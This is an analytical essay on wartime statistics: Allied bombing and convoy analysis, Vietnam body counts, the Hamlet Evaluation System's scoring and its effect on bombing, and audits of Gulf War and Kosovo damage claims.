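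The minute was weaker in its step from houses to morale. Cherwell wrote that people seemed to mind losing their homes more than having friends or even relatives killed. In Hull, "signs of strain were evident" after the loss of a tenth of the houses, so he expected ten times the damage to break morale in a German town. But nobody had seen the effects of ten times the damage, and signs of strain were not evidence that people were close to surrender. J. D. Bernal and Solly Zuckerman, the scientists studying Hull and Birmingham, published their findings nine days after the minute. They reported anxiety, but no mass antisocial behaviour and no measurable effect on the health of either town.

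After the war the United States Strategic Bombing Survey examined factories and records in Germany and interviewed people there. It estimated that bombing had made 7.5 million Germans homeless over the whole war. Cherwell had expected far more by 1943, from a much smaller weight of bombs. He was right that bombing would lower morale, and many people lost faith in victory and in their leaders. The heaviest bombing did little more harm to morale than moderate bombing. Under a police state, people went on working efficiently as long as they had the means, and German arms production roughly tripled between early 1942 and the summer of 1944. The British survey, in which Zuckerman played a leading part, concluded that attacks on transport had been the most effective.

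The bombing may still have been worthwhile. It forced Germany to keep guns, fighters and men at home. Tizard had recognised this benefit but thought a much smaller offensive could achieve it. The American survey called Allied air power "decisive in the war in Western Europe", with attacks on oil and transport contributing heavily. That verdict covers air power as a whole, so it does not show that the forecast about houses was right.

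### Why the results differed

The navy got much better feedback than Bomber Command. It knew which ships had sailed and which had arrived, so a researcher could compare hundreds of crossings within months. According to the American report, on days in late 1942 when U-boats were in contact with a convoy, they torpedoed 0.60 ships per day if the convoy had air cover and 1.75 if it did not. The comparison used the same convoys and similar numbers of U-boats. Bomber Command could see ruined streets in photographs but could not tell whether the residents were any closer to giving up, so its leaders could be wrong about morale for years without having to admit it.

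The naval and bombing analyses also had different aims. A ship arriving with its cargo was almost exactly what the navy wanted, whereas destroying houses was at least two causal steps away from victory. The naval researchers mostly had to improve a task that everyone already accepted, while the argument over bombing was partly about whether to build the force at all.

The research groups were also unusually free to bring bad news. Waters (2023), in *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*, reports Blackett's recollection that the groups found "the really vital problems" themselves instead of waiting for the services to hand them over. A Naval Submarine League review of Stephen Budiansky's book on Blackett adds that the British looked for regularities in the data first and for a theory later, if at all. Cherwell's minute started with a theory and turned to the data afterwards.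 The air force was defending its share of aircraft and factories against the army and navy at the time, and Portal and the air minister welcomed the minute as support. Critics called Tizard a defeatist. Bomber Command's wish to prove that it could win the war coloured its estimates of damage, and more sober figures came from outside the command.

The difference was one of degree. The Admiralty needed persuading to adopt large convoys, and the Air Staff to adopt shallow-set depth charges, but in both cases someone could produce a result that the doubters had agreed to accept as evidence.

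### McNamara and the crossover point

Robert McNamara's background was in the more successful side of wartime analysis. He taught at Harvard Business School, worked on bomber operations for the US Army Air Forces' Office of Statistical Control, and then used similar methods at the Ford Motor Company. At the Pentagon he reorganised the budget around missions instead of services. Gallitelli describes how this let officials compare programmes that served the same purpose. This approach suited procurement, where costs can be counted and a planner can at least compare a bomber with a missile meant for the same targets.

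Commanders in Vietnam had no such convenient unit for measuring progress. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009) contrasts the war with Normandy in 1944, where American officers could track their progress by the ground they took and the Germans they killed or captured, because both led towards victory. South Vietnam had few front lines, and troops could clear a village in the morning and lose it to the insurgents that night.

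At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, McNamara and the Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, set goals for General William Westmoreland, who led the American command in Vietnam (MACV). The goals included bringing more of the population into secure areas and wearing down enemy forces as fast as the enemy could put men into the field. Under this strategy, known as attrition, the "crossover point" is when enemy losses begin to exceed replacements and the enemy army starts to shrink. Westmoreland saw attrition as a step towards securing the villages.

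To judge whether the war in Vietnam had reached the crossover point, where enemy losses exceed gains from recruitment and infiltration, a commander needed figures for both. Estimating how long the enemy's decline would take also required its total strength. Of these quantities, American troops could try to count only the dead directly. Even perfect figures would not have shown how much decline the government in Hanoi would tolerate. In April 1967 Westmoreland told President Lyndon Johnson that the crossover point seemed to have been reached everywhere except in the two northernmost provinces. Johnson asked whether the enemy could not also add divisions if the United States did.

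### Counting the dead

After a fight, soldiers counted the bodies they found and their company radioed the figure to battalion headquarters, which passed it up the chain. In thick jungle or under fire, the count was often a guess. Daddis lists the common sources of error: "possible" kills, bodies that two units both counted, estimates, exaggeration and difficult ground. Westmoreland's side fairly replied that a count could also be too low, because the enemy carried away many of its dead and others died later of their wounds. But the two kinds of error need not cancel out, and nobody could tell from the total which was larger.

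The battalions, brigades and divisions that reported body counts also looked better when the counts were high, and outsiders rarely checked them. An infantry officer usually had about six months in command of a battalion to earn a report that would help his next promotion. Officers who served under Julian Ewell, commander of the 9th Infantry Division, described relentless pressure for higher counts. A 1970 Army War College study of professional standards recorded officers' complaints that superiors pushed them to falsify reports, including body counts. In the terms of incentive theory, sparing civilians was also part of an officer's job, but it was not measured.

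In 1974, Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed army generals who had served in Vietnam. Of those who responded, 61% said that units often inflated the body count, and about a quarter called it reasonably accurate. Only 2% considered it a valid measure of progress, according to Gallitelli. Daddis reports that, on a separate question, 55% called the kill ratio, enemy dead per American or allied death, a misleading guide to progress. The generals answered when the war was going badly, and they had good reason to distance themselves from a discredited number. Their answers still carry weight because they had received the figures and passed them on themselves.

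Operation Attleboro shows that even an accurate body count could mislead. In the autumn of 1966, American forces fought the communist 9th Division in Tay Ninh province, north-west of Saigon. They dropped 12,000 tons of bombs and reported 1,016 enemy casualties. General William DePuy, who led much of the fighting, was very satisfied. But from the second week of November the enemy mostly refused to fight and withdrew towards Cambodia. When the Americans left, the enemy returned with its political hold on the villages intact, which DePuy could not have learned from a more accurate casualty count.

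The most notorious figures come from Operation Speedy Express, which Ewell's division fought in the Mekong Delta from December 1968 to May 1969. The division reported 10,899 enemy dead and 748 captured weapons, or nearly 15 bodies for each weapon. Kevin Buckley of *Newsweek* investigated and argued in 1972 that many of the dead were civilians. The army replied that its helicopters killed many fighters at night or in flooded ground where troops could not recover weapons, and that many guerrillas and porters carried none. These explanations plausibly account for some of the gap, and the ratio alone cannot show how many of the dead were civilians. But an internal army inquiry, kept secret for decades, concluded that there was a fairly solid case for 5,000 to 7,000 civilian deaths. If so, roughly half of the deaths the division counted as successes may have been those of civilians it was supposed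 to protect.

### Who counted as the enemy

By 1967, Sam Adams, an analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), believed from captured documents that the enemy might have close to 600,000 people under arms or in support. The figure from Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV) was just under 300,000. Much of the gap came from the "self-defence" militia, villagers who mostly stayed at home, guarded their hamlets and laid traps.

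The two sides had to agree on a figure for a national intelligence estimate. In August 1967 Westmoreland's deputy, Creighton Abrams, warned in a cable that counting the militia would raise the total to between 420,000 and 431,000, when the press had been told 299,000. He feared that reporters would draw gloomy conclusions. After months of argument the CIA gave way, and the November 1967 estimate left the militia out of the military total and listed political organisers separately. Less than three months later, communist forces attacked towns and cities across South Vietnam in the Tet offensive.

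MACV had serious reasons for leaving the militia out of its total for enemy strength. Many of the militia were old people, women and boys with few weapons, and counting them with regular battalions would have made the total less informative. The earlier militia figures were also little better than guesses. Adams's side answered that mines and booby traps, which the militia helped to lay, caused a considerable share of American casualties. In 1982 CBS accused Westmoreland's command of conspiring to hide the enemy's strength, and Westmoreland sued. The two sides settled in 1985, before the jury reached a verdict.

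Whether or not militia belonged in the count of enemy strength, the count of enemy dead had to follow the same definition. Suppose the strength estimate excludes militia, the enemy gains 8,000 soldiers a month, and the Americans report 10,000 enemy dead a month. The enemy appears to be shrinking by 2,000 a month. If 3,000 of the dead were militia, it actually lost 7,000 soldiers and grew by 1,000. American troops had no reliable way to sort bodies by category, so a staff could announce the crossover point while the enemy's regular forces were still growing.

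### The Pentagon's own doubts

Some of the best evidence against attrition came from McNamara's own statisticians in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office, led by the economist Alain Enthoven. In May 1967 Enthoven told McNamara that the enemy had fired first in over 90% of company-sized firefights, and that over 80% had started with a well-organised enemy attack. Enemy losses rose and fell with how often the enemy chose to fight. Enthoven concluded that the enemy could probably hold its losses to about 2,000 a week however many troops the Americans sent.

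This was a stronger objection to the plan than inflated counts. If the enemy controls its own losses, sending more American battalions will not produce proportionally more enemy dead, and the enemy can delay the crossover point by resting. Who fired first is an imperfect test of control, because a patrol looking for a fight may still draw the first shot. But changes in losses over time also suggested that the enemy had control, as did DePuy's experience. He later admitted that he was surprised by how hard the Viet Cong, the southern insurgents, were to find, and said that they "controlled the battle better".

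In his memo, Enthoven used numbers to reach the sceptics' conclusion while the war was still escalating, and McNamara himself had privately begun to doubt that more troops would win. The government had a useful analysis but did not change its strategy to fit it. This is hard to reconcile with the common account that McNamara's faith in numbers caused the failure. In Pimentel (2025), for instance, body counts, sorties and bomb tonnage become the measure of success and hide the political will behind the insurgency. That fairly describes what those numbers left out.

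Daddis disputes the story on different grounds. He argues that the army had far too many measures, rather than relying on one. MACV's monthly progress reports covered force ratios, enemy incidents, air sorties, lost weapons, road security, control of the population and much else, and the Hamlet Evaluation System added more data. Few people analysed the results for meaningful trends, and officers had little experience of judging progress against an insurgency.

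Daddis argues that MACV's deeper problem was its failure to decide which threat took priority. Body counts made some sense against North Vietnamese regiments in the Central Highlands but were almost useless for judging whether insurgents were losing control of a village in the delta. An agreed strategy would have let staffs choose the few measures that mattered in each place, but without one, no measure had priority. Abrams, who replaced Westmoreland in 1968, thought population security was a better measure than body counts but never revised MACV's system, and Ewell continued to defend the body count.

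Daddis is persuasive about headquarters, but the older account, in which the body count dominated, still describes much of what happened in the field. A command can have dozens of measures on paper and still push its units towards one of them. MACV's indicators did not all affect a captain equally. The body count was available the same evening, it was easy to compare with the next company's, and a superior might ask for it by radio.

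### What case histories cannot settle

Historians write about the body count because America lost the war. They have much less reason to write about a supply office whose tables worked, or a commander who ignored a misleading chart. A collection of famous disasters therefore cannot show how often measurement goes wrong. People retell the convoy story because it was a success, so it has the opposite problem.

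These cases also don't show how commanders would have done without the numbers. Area bombing was already official policy when Cherwell wrote his minute, so his calculations may have done more to defend the policy than to bring it about. Westmoreland and many of his officers believed in destroying enemy units because of what they had learned in the Second World War and Korea. Without a body count, they might have fought much the same war, or they might have fought a better one.

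The Battle of the Atlantic provides some evidence about unaided judgement, and it is mixed. Waters, a former naval officer and Admiralty historian, points out that English and Dutch commanders in the seventeenth century knew the value of large convoys without Blackett's mathematics. Their successors in the Admiralty were just as confident of the opposite, and held that view for more than three years of war, until Blackett's group analysed the shipping losses.

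## Statistical tests of a wartime scoring system: the Hamlet Evaluation System

The Hamlet Evaluation System was a computerised record of security in the South Vietnamese countryside during the Vietnam War, with monthly entries for thousands of settlements. The economists Dell and Querubin (2017) say in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* that the data would probably not have survived if lawyers had not subpoenaed the tapes during a lawsuit involving IBM. With the tapes and the scoring rules, they could recalculate the wartime computer's scores and compare them with other records.

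The system began in October 1966, when McNamara asked the CIA for a way to measure progress in the villages. According to *Computing War Narratives* (Young, 2017), the CIA sent him a proposal within the week and got immediate approval. From January 1967, American advisers reported monthly on about 12,000 hamlets, the settlements that make up a Vietnamese village. A hamlet might have 50 people or 20,000.

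The Hamlet Evaluation System worked much like an early command dashboard. Each month it produced about 90,000 pages, including maps of every province with a letter grade at each hamlet. A second set showed which hamlets' grades had risen or fallen since the previous month. Analyses based on the data went to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Secretary of Defense and the president. Robert Komer, who ran the American programme to win control of the countryside, told reporters in 1967 that his staff could question the computer and "get answers of any kind".

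### Eighteen grades and a total

In the first version, the adviser for each district graded every hamlet from A (best) to E (worst) on 18 indicators. Nine concerned security, such as the state of the local guerrilla unit, the insurgents' political organisation and the hamlet's own defences. The other nine concerned government and development, including schools, clinics and public works. The program gave five points for an A, four for a B and so on down to one for an E, then added up the points.

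The wartime manual in NARA's *List of Scanned Documentation* (2023), a collection from the US National Archives, describes a hamlet with the following grades.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 37 | 4.1 |
| Development | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 17 | 1.9 |
| All 18 indicators | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 54 | 3.0 |

This hamlet's 54 points earned it a C, the grade for totals of 45 to 62. Yet it would get a B on security alone and a D on development alone. A hamlet with the two rows reversed, with good clinics and a serious guerrilla problem, would also have 54 points and a C. The overall letter was the same for both, but a careful analyst could tell them apart by the separate security and development scores stored in the database.

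The manual classed A, B and C hamlets as "relatively secure" and D and E hamlets as "contested". A hamlet needed at least 45 points to be classed as relatively secure, so a one-grade drop in its education rating could make it contested even if guerrillas had come no closer. NARA calls these score ranges arbitrary.

Hamlets under Viet Cong control received a V instead of grades, which could distort averages. If five hamlets score 5, 4, 4, 3 and 1, their average is 3.4. If the insurgents then take over the worst one, the average of the hamlets still being graded rises to 4.0. The reports counted V hamlets separately, so readers could avoid mistaking such a loss for an improvement if they checked both figures.

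### Replacing the advisers' judgement

The Pentagon soon had doubts about the grades and hired a research company, Simulmatics, to check the reports for April 1967. The company's American and Vietnamese researchers visited hamlets, went through records and interviewed residents and hamlet chiefs, then compared what they learned with the advisers' grades. They found that advisers did not grade all the indicators by a single standard. NARA gives no rate of agreement between raters, so it is hard to say how serious the inconsistency was. Dell and Querubin mention two studies from 1968 that found the grades did not always match actual conditions well.

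Under the revised system, which started in July 1969, advisers reported facts instead of assigning grades. They answered 169 questions, some monthly and some quarterly. One question was whether armed enemy forces had been present in the inhabited parts of the hamlet during the month, and the possible answers were no, once, sporadically or regularly. A computer then converted the answers into a letter grade, using the same rules for the whole country.

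The Hamlet Evaluation System sorted most of its questions into 19 groups, called submodels, on subjects such as enemy military activity, law enforcement and public health. For each submodel, the program first treated all five security classes as equally likely, then used Bayes' theorem to revise those probabilities after each answer. This required a table for every question, giving the probability of each answer for hamlets in each security class.

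The following calculation uses an imaginary submodel with two questions and invented probabilities. The adviser reports that no armed enemy entered the hamlet and that the enemy did not attack the local security forces.

| Class | Points | Chance at the start | Chance of "no armed enemy" in this class | Chance after first answer | Chance of "no attack" in this class | Chance after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
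| A | 5 | 20% | 95% | 47.5% | 90% | 62.9% |
| B | 4 | 20% | 60% | 30% | 60% | 26.5% |
| C | 3 | 20% | 30% | 15% | 40% | 8.8% |
| D | 2 | 20% | 10% | 5% | 20% | 1.5% |
| E | 1 | 20% | 5% | 2.5% | 10% | 0.4% |

Multiplying each final chance by its points and adding the results gives 4.5. The program rounded to the nearest whole number, which made the score a 5, or an A. If the 90% in the table had been 89%, the result would have been just under 4.5 and the submodel would have received a B.

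The real probabilities were not nearly precise enough for such distinctions. For one submodel, the designers sent military officers in the field a questionnaire that told them they would help design "a Bayesian processor". The officers' estimates varied widely, so the designers threw out those more than two standard deviations from the mean and averaged the rest. The revised system therefore still depended on judgement, but now that of the people who set the probabilities. Two advisers who reported the same facts would get the same letter, so the scores were more consistent, but not necessarily more valid.

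The program next combined the rounded submodel scores two or three at a time, in several stages, until one letter was left. When it combined two scores, it averaged them and rounded down, so an A and a B made a B. If that B was then combined with an A at each of the next two stages, the result was still a B. Without rounding between stages, the final score would be 4.875, which is comfortably an A. The rule for combining three scores was different and not symmetrical, so a single B did not always have this effect. But each stage discarded some information. The computer never printed or saved the unrounded scores, and planners received only the final letter for each hamlet.

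### What an adviser could find out

Belcher's *Sensing, Territory, Population* describes the advisers as "embodied sensors" whose job was to turn village life into data a computer could read. Most spoke little Vietnamese, so they relied on interpreters and on South Vietnamese officials, who might be describing the results of their own work.

The designers knew about some of these problems. The later form recorded whether an American adviser had visited the hamlet that month ("no" was an acceptable answer) and whether the information came from the district, the village or the hamlet itself. It also recorded whether the Vietnamese district chief disagreed with the answers and, if so, whether the chief was more optimistic or more pessimistic. An analyst could have used these entries to give less weight to second-hand reports, but the letter on the map did not show which ratings were based on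 them.

Standard questions also had an advantage over free-form reports. A RAND Corporation researcher had warned in the mid-1960s that many advisers regarded their Vietnamese colleagues as lazy or devious. Belcher writes that the designers used numbers partly to keep such prejudice out of the reporting.

Loyalty and fear were much harder to measure. One question asked how many households had members who took part in activities organised by the enemy, "by coercion or otherwise". A family that attended a Viet Cong meeting willingly would therefore be counted the same way as one that attended under threat, although a government trying to win them over would need to treat them very differently. None of the 18 indicators directly measured support for either side, but the first version's manual described people in relatively secure hamlets as generally pro-government and those in V hamlets as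 willing supporters of the Viet Cong.

From March 1970, a separate survey did ask people what they thought. Each month, Vietnamese interviewers questioned 15 residents in each of six randomly chosen hamlets per province. The results could give a rough picture of opinion across a region if people felt safe enough to answer honestly, but most hamlets would go unvisited for years.

Advisers also had reasons to report progress. David Donovan, who watched the data collection while serving in Vietnam, wrote in a 1985 memoir that overworked advisers filled in the forms hastily or left them to subordinates, and inflated the answers over time to feign progress. Dell and Querubin accept that haste and delegation were plausibly common but doubt that Donovan's experience was typical. They point out that scores tended to get worse between 1969 and 1973, when steady inflation should have pushed them up.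 This objection is reasonable but not conclusive, since honest scores might have fallen further. The probabilities were also secret, so an adviser who wanted a better letter grade could not work out exactly which answers would produce it, although anyone could guess that reporting fewer attacks would help.

### Do the scores contain any information?

Despite its many faults, the system produced more than noise. The political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher used it in *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* (2009) to study where civilians were most at risk. Insurgents targeted individuals mainly in places they largely but not completely controlled. Indiscriminate violence by American and South Vietnamese forces fell mainly on the places the insurgents dominated most. Both kinds of violence were less common in the most contested areas.

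Random errors would tend to blur such a pattern, so its appearance suggests that the scores tracked control at least roughly. The evidence is weaker because the ratings of control and the records of violence came from the same advisers' reports. An adviser with a gloomy view of a hamlet might have rated it worse on everything. But that habit would make reported violence rise steadily as government control weakened, so it would not explain why targeted killing was less common where the insurgents had full control.

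Dell and Querubin also found that large changes in a hamlet's score accompanied real changes in its security. They were more interested in small differences in score, because air force planners had used the scores to help choose where to bomb.

### Bombing on either side of a rounding line

More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam were not responses to fresh intelligence. Corps commanders planned most of these in advance, from a fixed allocation of flights. Planners once had to answer detailed questions before assigning a flight, but the military simplified the procedure as the air war grew. The hamlet's letter rating was one consideration, along with the position of friendly troops and the enemy's movements.

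Planners tended to bomb places where the insurgency was already growing, so comparing bombed hamlets with unbombed ones would not show what bombing did. Dell and Querubin avoided this problem by rebuilding the unrounded scores, using probability tables they found among uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair in Washington. They could then compare hamlets just below a rounding threshold with hamlets just above it, which were almost identical except that one group had a worse letter grade. Each hamlet entered the comparison only once, the first time it came near a threshold, and the main analysis covered about 12,200 hamlets.

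Hamlets just below a scoring cutoff did not differ in any militarily important way from those just above it. In the quarter after scoring, however, those just below it had air or artillery strikes near homes in 5.4 percentage points more months. This amounts to about one additional month with strikes during the quarter for every six hamlets just below the cutoff. Across the whole sample, strikes hit near homes in an average of 28% of months.

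Several checks support the conclusion that the letter caused the extra strikes. The two groups had been bombed a similar amount beforehand. In 1969, when the computer calculated the scores but nobody distributed them, hamlets below the line were no more likely to be bombed later. The letter also had no detectable immediate effect on ground operations, naval attacks, local militias or development teams. The strikes therefore probably caused the later differences between the groups.

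Those differences went against the purpose of the bombing. The table gives the estimated effect of going from no strikes to the average level of strikes in 26% of months. The ranges are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Outcome | Average in the sample | Estimated increase (percentage points) | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guerrilla squad in the village | 38% | 27 | 5 to 49 |
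| Insurgents' political organisation active | 25% | 25 | 6 to 45 |
| Armed insurgents present in the hamlet | 19% | 15 | 4 to 26 |
| Insurgent attack | 16% | 9 | −1 to 18 |

Bombing also made the local government 25 percentage points less likely to collect taxes and reduced access to primary school by 16 points. Dell and Querubin think strikes often hit civilians, whose anger helped the insurgents. Half the bombs dropped by the F-105, a common American aircraft, landed more than 447 feet from the target, and part-time guerrillas lived among their neighbours.

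The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. The ranges are wide, and the range for attacks includes zero. Falling below a line changed long-run bombing by 4.4 points, so the table's estimates come from scaling up a small difference almost sixfold. Many outcomes also come from the advisers' own forms. If advisers reported more insurgents after a strike to justify it, the harm would look greater than it was. Military records and opinion surveys collected separately show similar patterns, which makes this bias less likely.

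The estimates apply only to strikes that depended on a hamlet's letter grade. Planners with good intelligence about an important target would have bombed it whatever its grade, and the estimates do not measure the effects of those attacks. The effects of bombing may also differ in other wars. Jason Lyall's 2009 study of Chechnya, which Dell and Querubin cite, found that insurgent attacks fell substantially in villages that Russian forces had shelled.

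An earlier study of Vietnam by Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They used insurgent activity in July and August 1969 to predict which hamlets American forces would bomb in September, and found that bombing increased insurgent activity from September to November. Dell and Querubin object that a hamlet with many insurgents in July would probably have many in October even without bombing, which makes the 2011 result weaker evidence by itself.

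### Thousands of hamlets, and one

The researchers who trust these scores and the officers who distrusted them mostly used them for different purposes. Suppose each unrounded score is typically wrong by half a grade, at random in either direction. Nearly all of this error cancels out in an average of 2,500 hamlets, which is typically wrong by only a hundredth of a grade. Researchers can therefore detect quite small differences between large groups of hamlets.

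Letter grades can mislead a planner choosing between two hamlets with similar scores. If one scores 4.49 and the other 4.51, then given the typical error and no other information, the chance that the first is really less secure is about 51%, yet the computer would grade the first B and the second A. Most pairs of hamlets are further apart, and the letters are a better guide to them. An A hamlet is very probably safer than a D hamlet. But there were always some hamlets near a boundary between grades, and the map did not show which ones.

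Averaging does not remove an error that advisers have in common. If all of them graded a third of a grade too high, the average for 2,500 hamlets would be too high by the same amount. The month-to-month trend could still be right if the exaggeration stayed the same. If it grew, as Donovan alleged, the trend would show progress that had not happened. Changes to the system could also distort the trend, because a chart that spans them mixes changes in the war with changes in the scoring. In January 1971 a new formula gave more weight to political factors, and after American advisers withdrew in 1972, South Vietnamese officials filed the reports.

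This is less of a problem for the bombing study than for a progress chart. Even if every adviser was too optimistic, the comparison is unaffected as long as advisers on one side of a rounding line were no more optimistic than those on the other. Advisers never saw the unrounded scores, so they could not know which side a hamlet was on until the letter grade came out.

Using the letter grades to choose targets also made the system look better than it was. A hamlet that scored just below a grade cutoff was more likely to be bombed, and the bombing made it less secure. This lowered its next score, which made further bombing more likely. A reviewer who checked would have found that low grades predicted later trouble, and might have concluded that the grades were valid, even though some of that trouble came from bombing that the grades had helped to direct.

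Printing the decimals would have been an easy improvement, because a planner who saw scores of 4.49 and 4.51 would have known that the two hamlets were practically the same. But even the exact score could not show where in a hamlet the guerrillas were, or whether a bomb would hit them or their neighbors.

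## Audits and official reviews: battle damage claims and the war in Afghanistan

Inspectors can sometimes check a wartime figure against what it described, by visiting a bombed site or comparing a payroll with the soldiers present. Nobody did this thoroughly for the hamlets of South Vietnam, but official reviewers made many such checks for the air wars over Iraq in 1991 and Kosovo in 1999 and for the American effort in Afghanistan. They found that many of the figures were too high.

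### Bombs, hits and targets in 1991

In early 1991 a coalition led by the United States bombed Iraq and its army in Kuwait for 43 days. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, called the war perhaps the country's most successful of the century. The auditors had strike records for 862 strategic targets, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had assessed the damage to only 357. Commanders ordered repeat attacks to be safe, some of which were probably unnecessary.

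The auditors also checked claims about individual weapons.

| Claim | What GAO found |
|---|---|
| 80% of bombs from the F-117 stealth aircraft hit their targets | 55–80% of the bombs dropped hit, but only 75% of planned strikes released a bomb |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles had a 98% "launching system success rate" | Among missiles that analysts could assess, about as many failed to arrive as hit |
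| Laser-guided bombs achieved "one target, one bomb" | In a sample of 20 targets, the average was four bombs and the minimum two |

The F-117 claim was at the top of the range that GAO considered possible for bombs dropped. Much of the disagreement was over whether to calculate the hit rate from bombs dropped or from planned strikes. Multiplying GAO's range by the 75% release rate gives a 41–60% chance that a planned strike would hit, and a planner deciding how many aircraft to send needs this lower range.

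The 98% figure for Tomahawk missiles seems to describe only the start of the flight, since 282 of the 288 missiles launched went on to cruise towards their targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated in April 1991 that 85% had hit. If as many missiles failed to arrive as hit, the true hit rate cannot have been much above half. Even that rate was generous, because analysts counted a missile as a hit if it landed some distance away and a fragment damaged the target.

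Destroying targets did not always achieve what planners wanted. Bombing destroyed about two-thirds of the assessed bridges, railways and other supply targets, but most Iraqi ground forces had enough stocks and vehicles to stay adequately supplied until the ground war. Nuclear, biological and chemical sites had the highest success rate of any category, at 76%. But planners had known about less than 15% of Iraq's nuclear facilities, and the nuclear programme survived almost intact. Because the 76% figure excluded sites the Americans did not know about, it could be accurate and still mislead.

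### Counting tanks before the ground attack

The most important damage estimate concerned Iraqi armour, because General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, aimed to destroy roughly half of Iraq's ground equipment from the air before sending in troops. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Gulf War Report Pushes US to Try to Find Better Ways*, his staff believed that aircraft had destroyed 388 tanks in three divisions of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops. The House Armed Services Committee later checked this estimate against aerial photographs and found it at least 100% too high, and perhaps 134%, which means the true number was between about 166 and 194.

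Staff officers knew that pilots exaggerated, and tried to correct for it. At first they accepted 75% of the tank kills claimed by pilots of the A-10, a slow attack aircraft with no gun camera, but by the end they accepted only a third. A change in the running total could therefore reflect a change in the rule. *Report Says Air Attack Successes Overstated* (Roanoke Times, 1993) quotes the committee's finding that the Army, which was responsible for these assessments, "had little idea of how to do this". Photographs could also lead to undercounting, because a modern guided weapon might destroy a tank and leave only a small hole.

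GAO also cites a CIA study of 12 Iraqi divisions, which estimated that aircraft had destroyed 43% of their tanks before the ground war. The study counted every tank that had not moved as destroyed by aircraft, including any that had broken down, so even 43% may be too high. The overall figure was close to the goal, but it obscured how much of the Republican Guard, the most dangerous force, had survived. The estimate averaged only 21% for its three divisions, compared with 48% for the nine regular ones.

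None of this affected the outcome much, and the ground war was over in 100 hours. The Americans had also made a large error in the opposite direction, by overestimating the number of Iraqi troops. The Pentagon put it at more than 500,000, but a congressional study reported by the Los Angeles Times (1992) found that it may have been as low as 183,000 when the ground war began. Many had deserted. A commander with correct figures would have seen more tanks and far fewer soldiers to crew them. Schwarzkopf might then have bombed for another week, or attacked on the same day with more confidence, and an audit of the figures cannot show what he would have done.

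### Kosovo: 120 tanks, 93 or 26

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over its treatment of ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. Just after the bombing stopped, the Pentagon estimated that aircraft had destroyed 120 tanks. In September, NATO's review reduced this estimate to 93. Castle (1999) reported in *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* how the reviewers had classified 181 claimed strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns, which look much like tanks from the air.

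| Finding | Claimed strikes |
|---|---|
| Destroyed vehicle found on the ground | 26 |
| Accepted on other evidence | 67 |
| Duplicate report of another strike | 19 |
| Decoy | 9 |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 |

Double counting and decoys account for only 28 of the 181 claims. Uncertainty was a larger problem. Wrecks confirmed 14% of the claims, and NATO accepted 51%. If every unconfirmed strike was real, 85% of the claims were correct.

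In May 2000, *Newsweek* accused the military of a cover-up, citing a survey that had found 14 destroyed tanks. The British government's answer to a parliamentary question, in Hansard (2000), partly explains the difference. The 26 wrecks were 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns, and the 93 vehicles "successfully struck" included damaged ones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000) objected that the survey team's job was to study how munitions had worked, and that it reached some sites three months after the attack, which gave Serbian troops plenty of time to tow away whatever they could repair. The magazine also noted that the Serbian general who admitted losing only 13 tanks claimed to have shot down 47 NATO aircraft.

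These reasons support treating 26 as a minimum, but they don't establish the 93. NATO accepted a strike if one source besides the pilot's report supported it, and 55% of the accepted strikes had only one. That source might be cockpit video or an airborne controller, and a decoy that fooled the pilot could also look like a tank on the video or to the controller. Yugoslavia's arms-control declarations showed its tank holdings falling from 1,025 to 1,016 over the year. Repairs and dishonest reporting could each account for some of the difference between that drop of nine and the 93.

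Phil Haun, an A-10 pilot who flew 28 missions over Kosovo, went back in 2010 to see what some of the strikes had hit. *Attacking Fielded Forces* (Haun, 2019) describes two of them. Villagers confirmed the first, on a self-propelled gun that Haun had seen directly. Haun had believed for 11 years that the second was also a success. Its target was a long metal barn with fresh tank tracks leading to it, in a village where intelligence had reported Serbian armour. The tanks had left the day before, and the bombs killed a farmer's sheep.

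Haun considers the tank count a poor measure. If pilots are good at destroying tanks, the enemy hides them, so a low count may mean that the aircraft are succeeding. An air force could use this argument to explain away a disappointing count, but Haun does not use it to excuse the campaign. Serbian soldiers left their tanks hidden and drove from village to village in stolen cars, expelling people, and air attacks on the soldiers did not stop the expulsions.

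A claim to have deterred an enemy can sometimes be tested. In 1991 coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers with no confirmed kills, but officials credited the hunt with reducing launches. Launches fell from about five a day to one after the first ten days, then rose to three a day in the last week. GAO found no consistent relationship between the number of launches on a given day and the number of flights hunting launchers, so deterrence is a weak explanation for the fall.

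### Effects-based operations

Effects-based operations were an attempt to plan for results instead of counting destroyed targets. Planners chose the effect they wanted, then worked out what to attack to achieve it. They modelled the enemy as a system of linked nodes, such as power stations, telephone exchanges and political leaders, and looked for the nodes whose loss would have the most far-reaching effects on the system.

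The bombing of Iraq's electricity supply in 1991 shows the strengths and weaknesses of such reasoning. Attacks cut generating capacity from about 9,500 megawatts to about 1,000 and blacked out Baghdad. Planners had wanted to hit mainly transformers and switching equipment, so that Iraq could restore power fairly soon, but pilots also destroyed generators. The Pentagon later blamed this on poor damage assessment and faulty instructions, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Hails Gulf Victory but Admits Lapses*. Some planners had also hoped that the blackout would turn Iraqis against Saddam Hussein, but the US Air Force's own survey of the war found no evidence that it did.

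An engineer can predict how losing a substation will affect a grid, but not how the blackout will affect a dictator's popularity. Long chains of effects are also fragile. If a plan depends on five effects in sequence, and each has an 80% chance of occurring once the previous one has, the plan has only about a 33% chance of working (0.8⁵). When an effect depends on people's reactions, a planner has little basis for estimating its chance at 80% rather than 40%.

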